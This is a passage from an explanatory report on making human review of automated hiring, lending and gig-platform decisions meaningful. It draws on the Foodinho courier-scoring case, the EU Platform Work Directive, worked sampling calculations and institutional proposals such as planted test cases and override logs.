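The 30 per cent figure describes only people who complained, and they may differ greatly from those who did not. It therefore does not show that platforms get 30 per cent of all their decisions wrong. In the invented example below, reviewers judge every complaint correctly.

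| | Removals | Demotions |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Complaints about wrong decisions | 200 | 30 |
| Complaints about correct decisions | 450 | 70 |
| Share of complaints that succeed | 31% | 30% |
| Share of all decisions that were wrong | 10% | 30% |
| Share of wrong decisions corrected | 20% | 1% |

The success rates are almost identical, although the platform makes three times as many mistakes when it demotes posts as when it removes them, and corrects hardly any of the wrongful demotions. People notice when a post disappears, and are more likely to object if they know the removal was unfair. Few notice a demotion, and in this example those who do are equally likely to complain whether or not it was justified.

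The number of reversals sets a minimum for the number of errors. If reviewers were right to reverse 200 of 10,000 removals, at least 2 per cent of the removals were wrong. Finding out how many more were wrong would require examining removals that nobody complained about.

A higher reversal rate at the independent bodies does not prove that they are better at finding mistakes. Many of their cases come from people who have already lost a complaint to the platform and still thought it worth continuing. Default decisions can also raise the rate. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reported in 2025 that more than three-quarters of its first 1,500 or so decisions had gone against the platform, including cases it decided by default because the platform had not supplied the disputed content. Those default decisions do not show whether the platform's original decision was wrong.

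### A delivery courier's score

For people who work through a platform, a low ranking can mean less work. Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, gave each courier an "excellence score". It opened bookings for delivery shifts on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m., and couriers with higher scores could book first.

Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho twice. Eurofound's *Foodinho fined 2.6 million by the Italian data protection authority* (2023) summarises the first decision, from 2021, which found that couriers had no procedure for obtaining human intervention in algorithmic decisions. The second investigation began after press reports about the account of a courier who died in a road accident while making a delivery in Florence in October 2022. An employee disabled his account by hand, and the system then mistakenly sent him an automatic deactivation message.

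The resulting decision, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), describes how the score was calculated. In Florence, the number of completed orders counted for 45 per cent of the score, customer ratings for 33, work in high-demand shifts for 17, and missed shifts for 5. The score covered the last 28 days of activity, with recent days counting more.

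Foodinho then adjusted the scores to the range within each city. If the lowest courier had 4 and the highest had 5, it stretched the values between them to run from 0 to 5. Assuming that the stretch is even,

adjusted score = 5 × (courier's score − lowest score) ÷ (highest score − lowest score)

A courier who scored 4.6 in that city would get 3. If the weakest couriers left and the lowest score rose to 4.5, she would get 1, even though her work had not changed. A reviewer who checked her orders, ratings and attendance would find every entry correct.

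The company said that couriers could freely choose their shifts. The authority found that many shifts were full, including some every day in Rome and Milan, so couriers with lower scores could not get them. It concluded that the company used the score to make solely automated decisions with significant effects.

Foodinho denied this and submitted an expert report on human interventions. The report found 198 manual changes to scores and shifts over seven days across Italy, where 36,545 couriers had made at least one delivery that year. The authority considered this far too few to show human control. A low number of changes could also mean that few scores needed correcting, just as a low override rate can. The authority's stronger objection was that the changes came after the software had assigned the scores, so they were no evidence that a person had helped to assign them.

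Couriers could submit a general complaint if they disagreed with their customer ratings, which were only one of the four parts of the score. But they couldn't see which order or customer a rating came from, so they had almost nothing specific to dispute. The company did not explain how it handled these complaints or what their outcomes were.

The expert report was weaker still on deactivated accounts. Foodinho said that its staff checked these cases manually, and the experts tested this by searching the company's records for deactivations linked to an operator's email address. The search would have missed any that the system carried out alone, so it could only confirm that people were involved. The experts also argued that the workload was light enough for people to handle, but they used a lower daily number of deactivations than the inspectors found and left out 53,861 temporary blocks in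 2022. Like the Amsterdam court in the Uber case, the authority wanted evidence that the human check made a difference, but received none.

The inspectors also found a second score that the company said it had not known about. Glovo's system had given every Italian courier a fixed rating of 4.5, left over from a business model that Foodinho did not use in Italy. The rating did not affect shifts, but it suggests that local managers knew little about the software they were supposed to oversee.

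The authority fined Foodinho €5 million. The company did not contest the measures, according to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, and received another 90 days to carry them out.

Better handling of individual complaints would not have solved the whole problem. In November 2023 a court in Palermo ruled that the scoring system discriminated against many couriers, including disabled and older people and those with particular family circumstances (ANSA, 2023). High-demand shifts were generally on Saturday and Sunday evenings. A mother who could not work then would have had a low score that was accurate under the company's rules. She would have needed the company to change those rules. The court ordered the company to draw up a plan to remove the discriminatory effects.

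### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, links reviews of individual decisions to changes in the system that helped make them. Its rules on algorithms protect self-employed couriers as well as employees, and cover software that helps decide who gets work, how much they earn and when they work.

Under the directive, software may still allocate shifts, but only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or terminate an account. Foodinho's automatic blocks would be hard to reconcile with that rule. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its systems, give them the training and authority to override those systems, and protect them from dismissal or discipline for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, with the workers' representatives taking part.

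A courier can ask for an explanation of an automated decision and then for a review, and the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is no longer possible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing or dropping the software. This last duty goes further than the DSA's complaint rules, which let a platform restore individual posts without changing the rule that demoted them.

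Under the directive, a reviewer must correct a decision that infringes a courier's rights, but a low place in the queue for shifts may not infringe any. If the mother in Palermo has an accurate score and the criteria are lawful, she can expect only an explanation.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, so there is no evidence yet of how well these reviews work. Even a successful review will often come too late to give a courier the Saturday evening shift she missed. She would need compensation, and calculating it would require records of which shifts were open, who booked them and what her score was at the time. In January 2026 a judge in Milan asked Glovo's Italian company for records of this kind in a case brought by four couriers. LaPresse's *Work, Glovo in court* (2026) reports that the company said it had abolished the incentive system and deleted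 the data.

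## Institutional designs for making later review substantive

Later review depends on arrangements that an organisation makes before anybody complains. If a company has deleted its records, for example, even a willing reviewer can't work out which shifts a courier lost. In the rescue formula, such arrangements can raise the share of wrongful rejections that reviewers open, the chance that they recognise an error, or the chance that their correction stands.

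In September 2025, the EDPS published recommendations that adopt four conditions for effective oversight from a 2024 paper by Sterz and colleagues. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to depart from it, and intentions that suit the job. The EDPS expects the organisation, not the individual reviewer, to create these conditions. But a reviewer could meet all four and still never see the applications that the software refused outright, so the organisation also has to decide which files reviewers examine.

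### Reading a random sample of the rejected files

The employer with 800 unread applications, 30 of them from suitable people, could have the software pick some at random for a recruiter, who reads them without seeing their ranks and marks anyone she would interview. If she reads an eighth of the files, the employer multiplies the number she marks by eight to estimate how many suitable people the software missed.

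A small sample can easily contain none of them. The chance of this is

(770 ÷ 800) × (769 ÷ 799) × (768 ÷ 798) × …

with one fraction for each file she reads. In the table, the fourth column gives the largest number of suitable people among the 800 that would still leave at least a 5 per cent chance of drawing none.

| Files read | Chance that none of the 30 is among them | Suitable people expected | Suitable people a clean sample could still miss | Reading time at 25 an hour |
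|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 21% | 1.5 | 56 | 1.6 hours |
| 75 | 5% | 2.8 | 29 | 3 hours |
| 100 | 2% | 3.8 | 22 | 4 hours |
| 200 | Under 0.1% | 7.5 | 10 | 8 hours |

An employer that reads 40 files and finds no suitable people might announce that its software works, although the software could have missed 56 of them. The table's figures also depend on the recruiter recognising every suitable person whose file she reads. If she recognises only 60 per cent of them, she has about a 40 per cent chance of finding nobody in 40 files and a 9 per cent chance in 100.

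Measuring the problem takes many more files than detecting it. If the recruiter finds four suitable people in 100 files, the best estimate for all 800 is 32, but the true number could plausibly be from about 10 to nearly 80. Reading 400 files would narrow the range to roughly 20 to 40. The total number of applications matters much less than the number read. If there were 8,000 unread files with 300 suitable people among them, reading 78 would give the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one as reading 75 does here.

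Small groups need separate samples. Suppose 80 of the 800 applicants are over 55, and three of those 80 are suitable. A random sample of 75 files would include only seven or eight from this group. The recruiter would have to read 50 of the 80 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the three. The EDPS recommends samples that cover different groups, with more checks where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

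The ICO's *Human review*, part of its guidance on auditing AI, advises organisations to document the size of the sample and the error rate they will tolerate. Doing this in advance prevents them from stopping at the first clean result. The employer might decide to read 100 of the 800 files, and then the other 700 if two or more of the first 100 people are suitable. If 30 of the 800 people were suitable and the recruiter recognised them all, this rule would trigger the full reading about 91 per cent of the time. If only four were suitable, the figure would be about 8 per cent.

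Without such a rule, sampling does not help people whose files no one reviews. The EDPS also points out that reviewers usually take samples after decisions have taken effect, so the harm may already have happened.

### Second looks at refused loans

A lender can ask its staff to reconsider refusals, usually those closest to the cut-off. This takes little time if the file is already open, but staff may have their own reasons to refuse again.

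In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2008) tested a second look at marginal refusals by a South African lender whose managers thought branch staff were too strict. In late 2004, about 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches. Staff approved 1,405, judged 705 to be hopeless risks and classed 787 as marginal refusals. Software then chose 325 of the marginal group at random and told the loan officer that these applications were "approved".

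Head office had told staff to follow the message, but they lent to only 53 per cent of the 325. Branch pay depended partly on how loans performed, and the lender had not changed this for the experiment. Staff lent to 2 per cent of the marginal applicants whom the software left as rejected.

Six to twelve months later, those chosen for a second look were more likely than the others to have kept their jobs. They had higher incomes and had gone hungry less often, but reported more stress and depression. Karlan and Zinman found some evidence that the extra loans were profitable for the lender, though much less so than its ordinary loans. The loans were expensive. A customer who borrowed 1,000 rand paid back 1,470 over four months.

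Results from the Philippines were less encouraging for borrowers. Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access*, used credit scoring to randomly assign loans to marginal applicants in Manila who ran small businesses. They did not find support for the usual claim that such credit raises profits, business size and household spending. So even if a lender is right that a refused applicant would have repaid, the applicant may gain little from the loan.

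Second looks at cases near the cut-off miss the largest errors, as a referral band does. The South African software selected for a second look none of the 705 applicants whom staff had called hopeless.

### Lending to a few people below the cut-off

To find out whether the people it still refuses would have repaid, a bank has to lend to some of them, because neither sampling nor a second look can show this. It selects a few at random, records each person's chance of selection, makes the loans and waits to see whether they repay.

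The bank in the earlier example approved 600 of 1,000 applicants, and 570 of those 600 repaid. It knew only that between 57 and 97 per cent of all 1,000 would have repaid. Suppose it lends to 40 of the 400 people it refused, and 24 of them repay. This suggests that about 240 of the 400 would have repaid, or 81 per cent of all applicants, give or take about 6 points. If a default costs £1,000 and a repaid loan earns £150, the bank loses £12,400 on the 40 loans.

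The bank can reduce the loss by making smaller loans or by choosing more people from just below the cut-off. Unequal chances of selection do not bias the estimate if the bank weights people to allow for them, so that someone with a one in two chance counts as two people and someone with a one in twenty chance counts as twenty. But the bank must lend to everyone the lottery picks. When the South African staff turned down 47 per cent of the applicants they were told to approve, the repayment records again covered only people whom staff had chosen.

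Few lenders have approved loans at random and let researchers study them. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses a sample of randomly approved small loans and names only one earlier series of studies with similar data. The paper found that methods for handling rejected applicants gave misleading results when tested only on accepted customers.

*How Costly is Noise?* (2021) uses a cheaper method to assess refused mortgage applicants, checking whether they fell behind on any other kind of loan in the following two years. More than 90 per cent of all applicants had at least one loan product on their credit report. Their record on other loans is some evidence of their general reliability, but a person who keeps up with a car loan might still have struggled with a mortgage. The method also can't assess people with no other credit.

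An employer can run a version of the lottery by interviewing a few low-ranked candidates. Each interview takes about an hour and costs much less than a bad loan, but the employer would have to hire a candidate to learn how well she does the job. The lottery is ethically harder for lenders, because some of the people they select will default and may lose more than the bank does.

### Sending reviewers to likely errors

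A reviewer who reads rejected files at random wastes most of her time, since 770 of the 800 come from unsuitable people. If software could pick out the likely mistakes, she could start with those.

*Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes a tool for choosing which decisions to review. The tool scores each candidate twice, once with her real details and once with her protected characteristics, such as sex, race and age, reset to those of the advantaged group. It then ranks decisions by the size of the difference. Barach reports that reviewers who examined the top-ranked 1 per cent of decisions would find half of the "harmed" candidates. If they picked files by membership of a disadvantaged group, they would have to examine 32 per cent to find as many.

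A candidate counts as harmed if the software rejected her but would have advanced her after the reset, whether or not she could do the job. This definition excludes a suitable applicant whose work history the software misread, but includes a poor applicant if the reset would lift her over the threshold.

The reset already identifies everyone who meets the definition of a harmed candidate. Harmed candidates made up 0.9 per cent of the decisions in the main test, so an auditor could find all of them by examining only the rejections that the reset reverses. Barach's figure of half the harmed candidates found in 1 per cent of the files comes from ranking files by the size of the difference, a less direct way to use the same calculation. It does not show that reviewers can find half of an employer's wrongful rejections by examining so few files.

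The ranking's advantage also shrinks quickly as reviewers try to reach more of the harmed candidates. To reach 80 per cent of them, reviewers must check 34 per cent of decisions with the ranking and 57 per cent with the group method. To reach 90 per cent, they must check 54 per cent with the ranking and 64 per cent with the group method.

Barach's test used US census records rather than job applications. He trained a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as advancing a candidate. The model used sex, race and age directly. Many employers would remove those fields, and the tool would then have to reset proxies for them, such as a career break. Barach acknowledges that it cannot detect proxies that nobody has listed. Even after he corrected every flagged decision, women advanced at only 45 per cent of the rate for men.

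The method could still help an employer look for a known kind of discrimination. Suppose the software ranked six of the 30 suitable people too low because of age or sex and misread the CVs of the other 24. A perfect version of the method would lead the reviewer only to those six. To learn about the other 24, the employer would need a random sample, or recruiters who can search beyond the list as they do at Jobindex.

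### A first judgement before the score

A reviewer who sees the score before reading the file may just look for reasons to agree with the score. To prevent this, the bank can hide the score until she has read the file and recorded a decision with a short reason. She then sees the score and may change her decision, but the record keeps both decisions.

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites experiments in which this kind of prompt improved how people worked with an algorithm. The EDPS notes that some hospitals encourage doctors to interpret a scan before seeing the software's output, and suggests this approach for non-urgent work. Most of this evidence comes from outside lending and hiring.

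Recording a reviewer's answer before and after she sees the score shows how much the score influences her. Suppose she first disagrees with the score in 40 of 200 files, then changes her answer to match it in 38 of them. A supervisor would have good reason to look at those 38 files, although the reviewer may have been correcting her own mistakes.

Requiring a reviewer to record her decision before she sees the software's score takes a lot of time, because she has to read every file properly. It also works badly if the order of the files reveals the ranking, or if she knows that the software sends her only borderline cases. A tired reviewer may type "approve" each time just to see the score.

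### Facts, time and freedom to disagree

A reviewer with the same data as the model has little to add if the model already uses those data well. The lender can give her more information by adding a free-text box to the form, attaching the original documents and letting her phone the applicant. The best evidence for this comes from the suppliers and the Chinese loan officers described earlier, whose changes helped most where they knew something the software did not. *Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who asks why a pupil is failing and learns that he cares for his siblings.

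Explaining the score to reviewers does not always improve their decisions. Loan evaluators in two field experiments made better decisions when they saw the algorithm's reasons. But the EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose treatments less accurately when the software recommended the wrong antidepressant and gave a simple explanation.

New facts are useful only if the reviewer has time to consider them. The EDPS and the ICO both want organisations to set workloads that allow this, but neither says how many minutes a review should take, which would have to depend on the task. An employer could calculate the time needed from its own files. If a proper reading takes five minutes and a recruiter can concentrate for six hours a day, she can read 72 applications a day. With 900 applications, the employer needs twelve and a half days of her time, or has to treat some of the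 rejections as automated.

Most of the evidence on workload comes from failures. Between 2016 and 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared tax and welfare records and sent people demands for repayment. Staff were supposed to check the notices, but the EDPS reports that many did not, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy. A minimum time per file might not have helped, since a reviewer can leave a file open while doing something else.

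Targets and bonuses can also discourage a reviewer who has found an error from acting on it. Suppose a loan officer earns £5 when a borrower she approves repays and loses £50 when one defaults. If *p* is the chance of repayment, approving the loan pays her only if

5*p* > 50(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 91 per cent. A bank that earns £150 on a good loan and loses £1,000 on a bad one would want her to approve anyone above 87 per cent. She will therefore refuse everyone in between, even if she reads their files perfectly. The South African experiment suggests that this happens in practice.

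The EDPS says that reviewers need to be able to override a system without fear of explicit or implied consequences. A bank could judge a loan officer on all her overrides in a year, so that one default does not cost her a bonus. It could also ask for a written reason both when she agrees with the score and when she overrides it. Some agencies require written reasons and a supervisor's approval only for overrides, a practice Green thinks researchers should evaluate. Such a rule may stop careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the quickest way to finish a file. Protection could also shield an officer who overrides out of prejudice, so the bank still needs to check her decisions.

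### Planted cases

Airports test X-ray screeners by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real luggage and telling the screeners at once whether they caught or missed them. The EDPS recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, as a model for reviewers who might lose concentration because real errors are rare. The ICO suggests a related "mystery shopping" exercise, in which an organisation gives reviewers misleading information to test whether their input is meaningful.

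A lender could test its reviewers by writing realistic applications, attaching scores that contradict them, and mixing them with real files. It would also need to plant applications with correct scores, because otherwise a reviewer could pass the test by overriding every score.

Suppose a reviewer is tested on 25 wrong scores and 25 correct ones, and she corrects 15 of the wrong scores but overturns two of the correct ones. She catches 60 per cent of errors and wrongly overturns 8 per cent of correct decisions. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of real cases, at those rates she will correct 30 decisions in every 1,000 files and wrongly overturn 76. Her review would reduce the total number of errors only if the system were wrong more than about 12 per cent of the time.

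These estimates are rough, because two mistakes in 25 cases are consistent with a true rate from 1 to 26 per cent. A larger test takes more of her time, about four hours for 50 files at five minutes each. The employer must also remove fictional candidates before they take real people's places on a shortlist.

The test covers only errors that its designers thought of. Reviewers may learn to spot the invented files, or become more alert than usual because errors suddenly seem common.

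### Override logs tied to outcomes

A log of reviewers' decisions can show what happened to real applicants, which planted cases cannot do because their applicants are invented. The lender records the score, the reviewer's decision and reason, and, later, whether the borrower repaid. The ICO already expects organisations to log overrides and the reasons for them. Green also proposes that agencies check overrides for racial disparities.

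The fairest way to judge a reviewer's approvals below the cut-off is to compare those borrowers with the ones the software approved just above it, since both groups were close to refusal. If 6 of the 60 people she approved below the cut-off default, the rate is 10 per cent, but with so few cases the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 20 per cent. When she refuses someone the software would have approved, there is no loan and so no repayment outcome to log. Only lending to a few of those people at random would show whether she was right.

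Recorded reasons also help the developers of the next model. Kozodoi and colleagues describe a lender whose staff reject some high-scoring applicants because of court judgments for debt, which the model's data does not include. If staff logged the reason, developers would know why those applicants are missing from the approved loans.

Logs take little effort to keep but are easy to misread. According to the EDPS, an external audit found that Spanish police accepted 95 per cent of the recommendations from VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. That figure alone is as ambiguous as any low override rate.

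### A second reviewer

When an applicant appeals, the analyst who refused the application may defend that decision. One remedy is to give the appeal to someone else, as Colorado's draft rules would require where feasible. The ICO's audit guidance says that reviewers should be independent and that their reporting lines should reflect this.

The EDPS describes two forms of the four-eyes principle. In one, a second reviewer checks the first reviewer's decision, which suits cases where there is time to deliberate. In the other, the two reviewers judge the file separately without knowing each other's answer, so the first decision does not influence the second.

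If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of errors and their misses are unrelated, both will miss only 16 per cent. But if they miss the same errors because the file omits the same fact, the second review catches nothing more and doubles the bank's review costs. An independent second reviewer therefore works best when given new information, such as the applicant's own account. Second review also helps only people who appeal, unless the bank sends some unchallenged refusals for it as well.

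### Reopening similar cases

A successful appeal normally corrects one decision, but the cause of the error may have affected many others. Suppose a reviewer discovers that a credit bureau has merged the records of two people with the same name. The bank could search its refusals for other merged records, ask the bureau to correct those records, and score the applicants again. If it finds 340 such cases and 25 of the applicants now pass the cut-off, one complaint has helped 25 people, most of whom may never have suspected an error.

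The ICO tells organisations to make sure they can review decisions again if, for example, one reviewer turns out to be "rogue". When something goes wrong, the EDPS wants the whole process investigated, including the alerts, procedures and workload, before anyone blames the reviewer. It also recommends using the results of sampling to inform changes to the system.

Reopening cases depends on records that many organisations delete, sometimes because data protection law requires it. Reopening works better for loans than for jobs, since a bank can lend to 25 more people but an employer may have filled its only vacancy. The ICO offers no evidence on how often organisations reopen cases or how many people benefit.

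### Green's case for proof before use

Any of these designs could fail in a particular bank or agency, so Green wants institutions to test their human oversight before they rely on it. He examined 41 laws and policies on human oversight of government algorithms. He concluded that, according to most research, people can't do what the policies ask of them, and that the policies make a bad algorithm easier to defend because officials can point to the person who checks it.

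He thinks better training and design may help, but only up to a point. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to check its predictions, which can be harder than making their own.

Under his proposal, an agency first has to justify using the algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the software was. For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how trustworthy it is and how much the decision needs individual discretion.

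| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people; algorithm used where research shows a benefit | People only |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people; algorithm used where research shows a benefit |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must then show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on members of the public, which are quick and cheap, and repeating them with the professionals who will use the system. The agency would publish its justification and could not begin using the system until the public or an elected body approved it. His model for this approval is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology. Once the system was in use,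 the agency would keep monitoring its staff.

His proposal is for governments, and private lenders have no council to consult. A regulator could still adopt its burden of proof by requiring an employer to produce the results of its planted cases and random samples before claiming that a manager's review was meaningful. This would make token review harder to disguise, because a log showing that the manager opened the files would not be enough.

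The main objection is practical. An employer can't easily prove that review improves hiring when it never learns how rejected candidates would have performed, and a small firm may find the experiments too expensive. A strict rule might lead firms to automate decisions fully instead. Green would accept full automation for trustworthy systems and simple decisions, where he thinks too much human involvement can make matters worse.

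### Institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, who with Ruschemeier criticised the AI Act's approach to automation bias, has proposed a broader set of checks. He borrows the idea of institutionalised distrust from democratic theory, which holds that people have better reason to trust a government with safeguards, such as elections, courts and term limits, against officials who may be mistaken, biased or self-interested. The EDPS summarises six principles that Laux derives for human oversight, and the examples show how a bank might apply them.

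| Principle | Example in a bank |
|---|---|
| Justification | It publishes why it uses the scoring model and what it expects from it |
| Periodic mandates | It changes its outside auditor every few years |
| Collective decisions | Three people decide difficult appeals |
| Limited powers | The team that sells loans cannot also judge complaints |
| Legal accountability | A refused applicant can challenge the decision in court |
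| Transparency | It publishes how its reviewers did on planted cases |

The approach suits this problem because it does not depend on finding an unusually alert or fair-minded reviewer. But the principles can conflict. An auditor who leaves after three years may have only just learned how the model works, and three people who share a prejudice may reinforce it. The EDPS cites research suggesting that the whole approach may fail if an organisation's norms are biased. Laux does not claim that his principles would make AI systems free of risk.

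The EDPS would reject systems that are unreliable or violate people's rights, such as emotion recognition in recruitment, because having a person check their output makes them look more acceptable than they are. For other systems, it calls for standard measures of how well human oversight works.

### Spending the money on the model instead

Some critics would rather spend money on a better model than on human review. Correcting a model changes how it treats all later applicants, whereas a reviewer handles one file at a time and may make the decision worse. In the EU Policy Lab's study, recruiters and bankers followed a discriminatory AI as readily as a fair one. *Bias in the Loop* (Kern and Kreuter, 2026), which reports an experiment with 2,784 participants, warns that asking people to review AI suggestions can trigger biases that reduce their performance. The ICO's guidance lists reviewers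 introducing errors into a system as a risk that organisations should control.

Kozodoi and colleagues found that guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved, and adding those guesses to the training data, improved the models only modestly, while better testing helped more. Their testing method repeatedly assigns probable outcomes to rejected applicants and measures the model on accepted and rejected applicants together. When a lender used it to decide how many applicants to accept, the results suggested about 8 per cent more profit. The researchers did not measure how many wrongful rejections this would prevent.

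Whether an employer should invest in human review or better software depends partly on how many vacancies it has. In the hiring example, reading all 800 files recovers about 16 suitable people but takes 32 hours, plus 35 hours of interviews with unsuitable candidates. At £25 an hour, that is a little over £100 for each suitable person. If a £40,000 improvement to the software raised the number of suitable people in the top 200 from 70 to 80, an employer with 50 such vacancies a year would gain 500 suitable candidates in the first year, at £80 each. An employer with five vacancies would pay £800 each and would do better to read the files.

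But a better model still can't use a fact that nobody has recorded, such as the German bank customer's severance pay. Corrêa and colleagues add that a person can answer for a decision in a way that software cannot, and can respond to somebody's circumstances. These are reasons to keep reviewers for unusual cases and appeals, even where the model predicts better on average, but weaker reasons to have someone approve thousands of routine scores.

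The employer would also need people to check whether spending the £40,000 had helped. The software can't show how many suitable candidates it still ranks below 200th place, so a recruiter would have to read a sample of those candidates' files. Kozodoi and colleagues likewise needed randomly approved loans to test their methods on the whole range of applicants. An employer with a limited budget could reasonably start by having someone read about 100 randomly chosen rejected files, which takes four hours, and use the results to decide between a better model and more reviewers.
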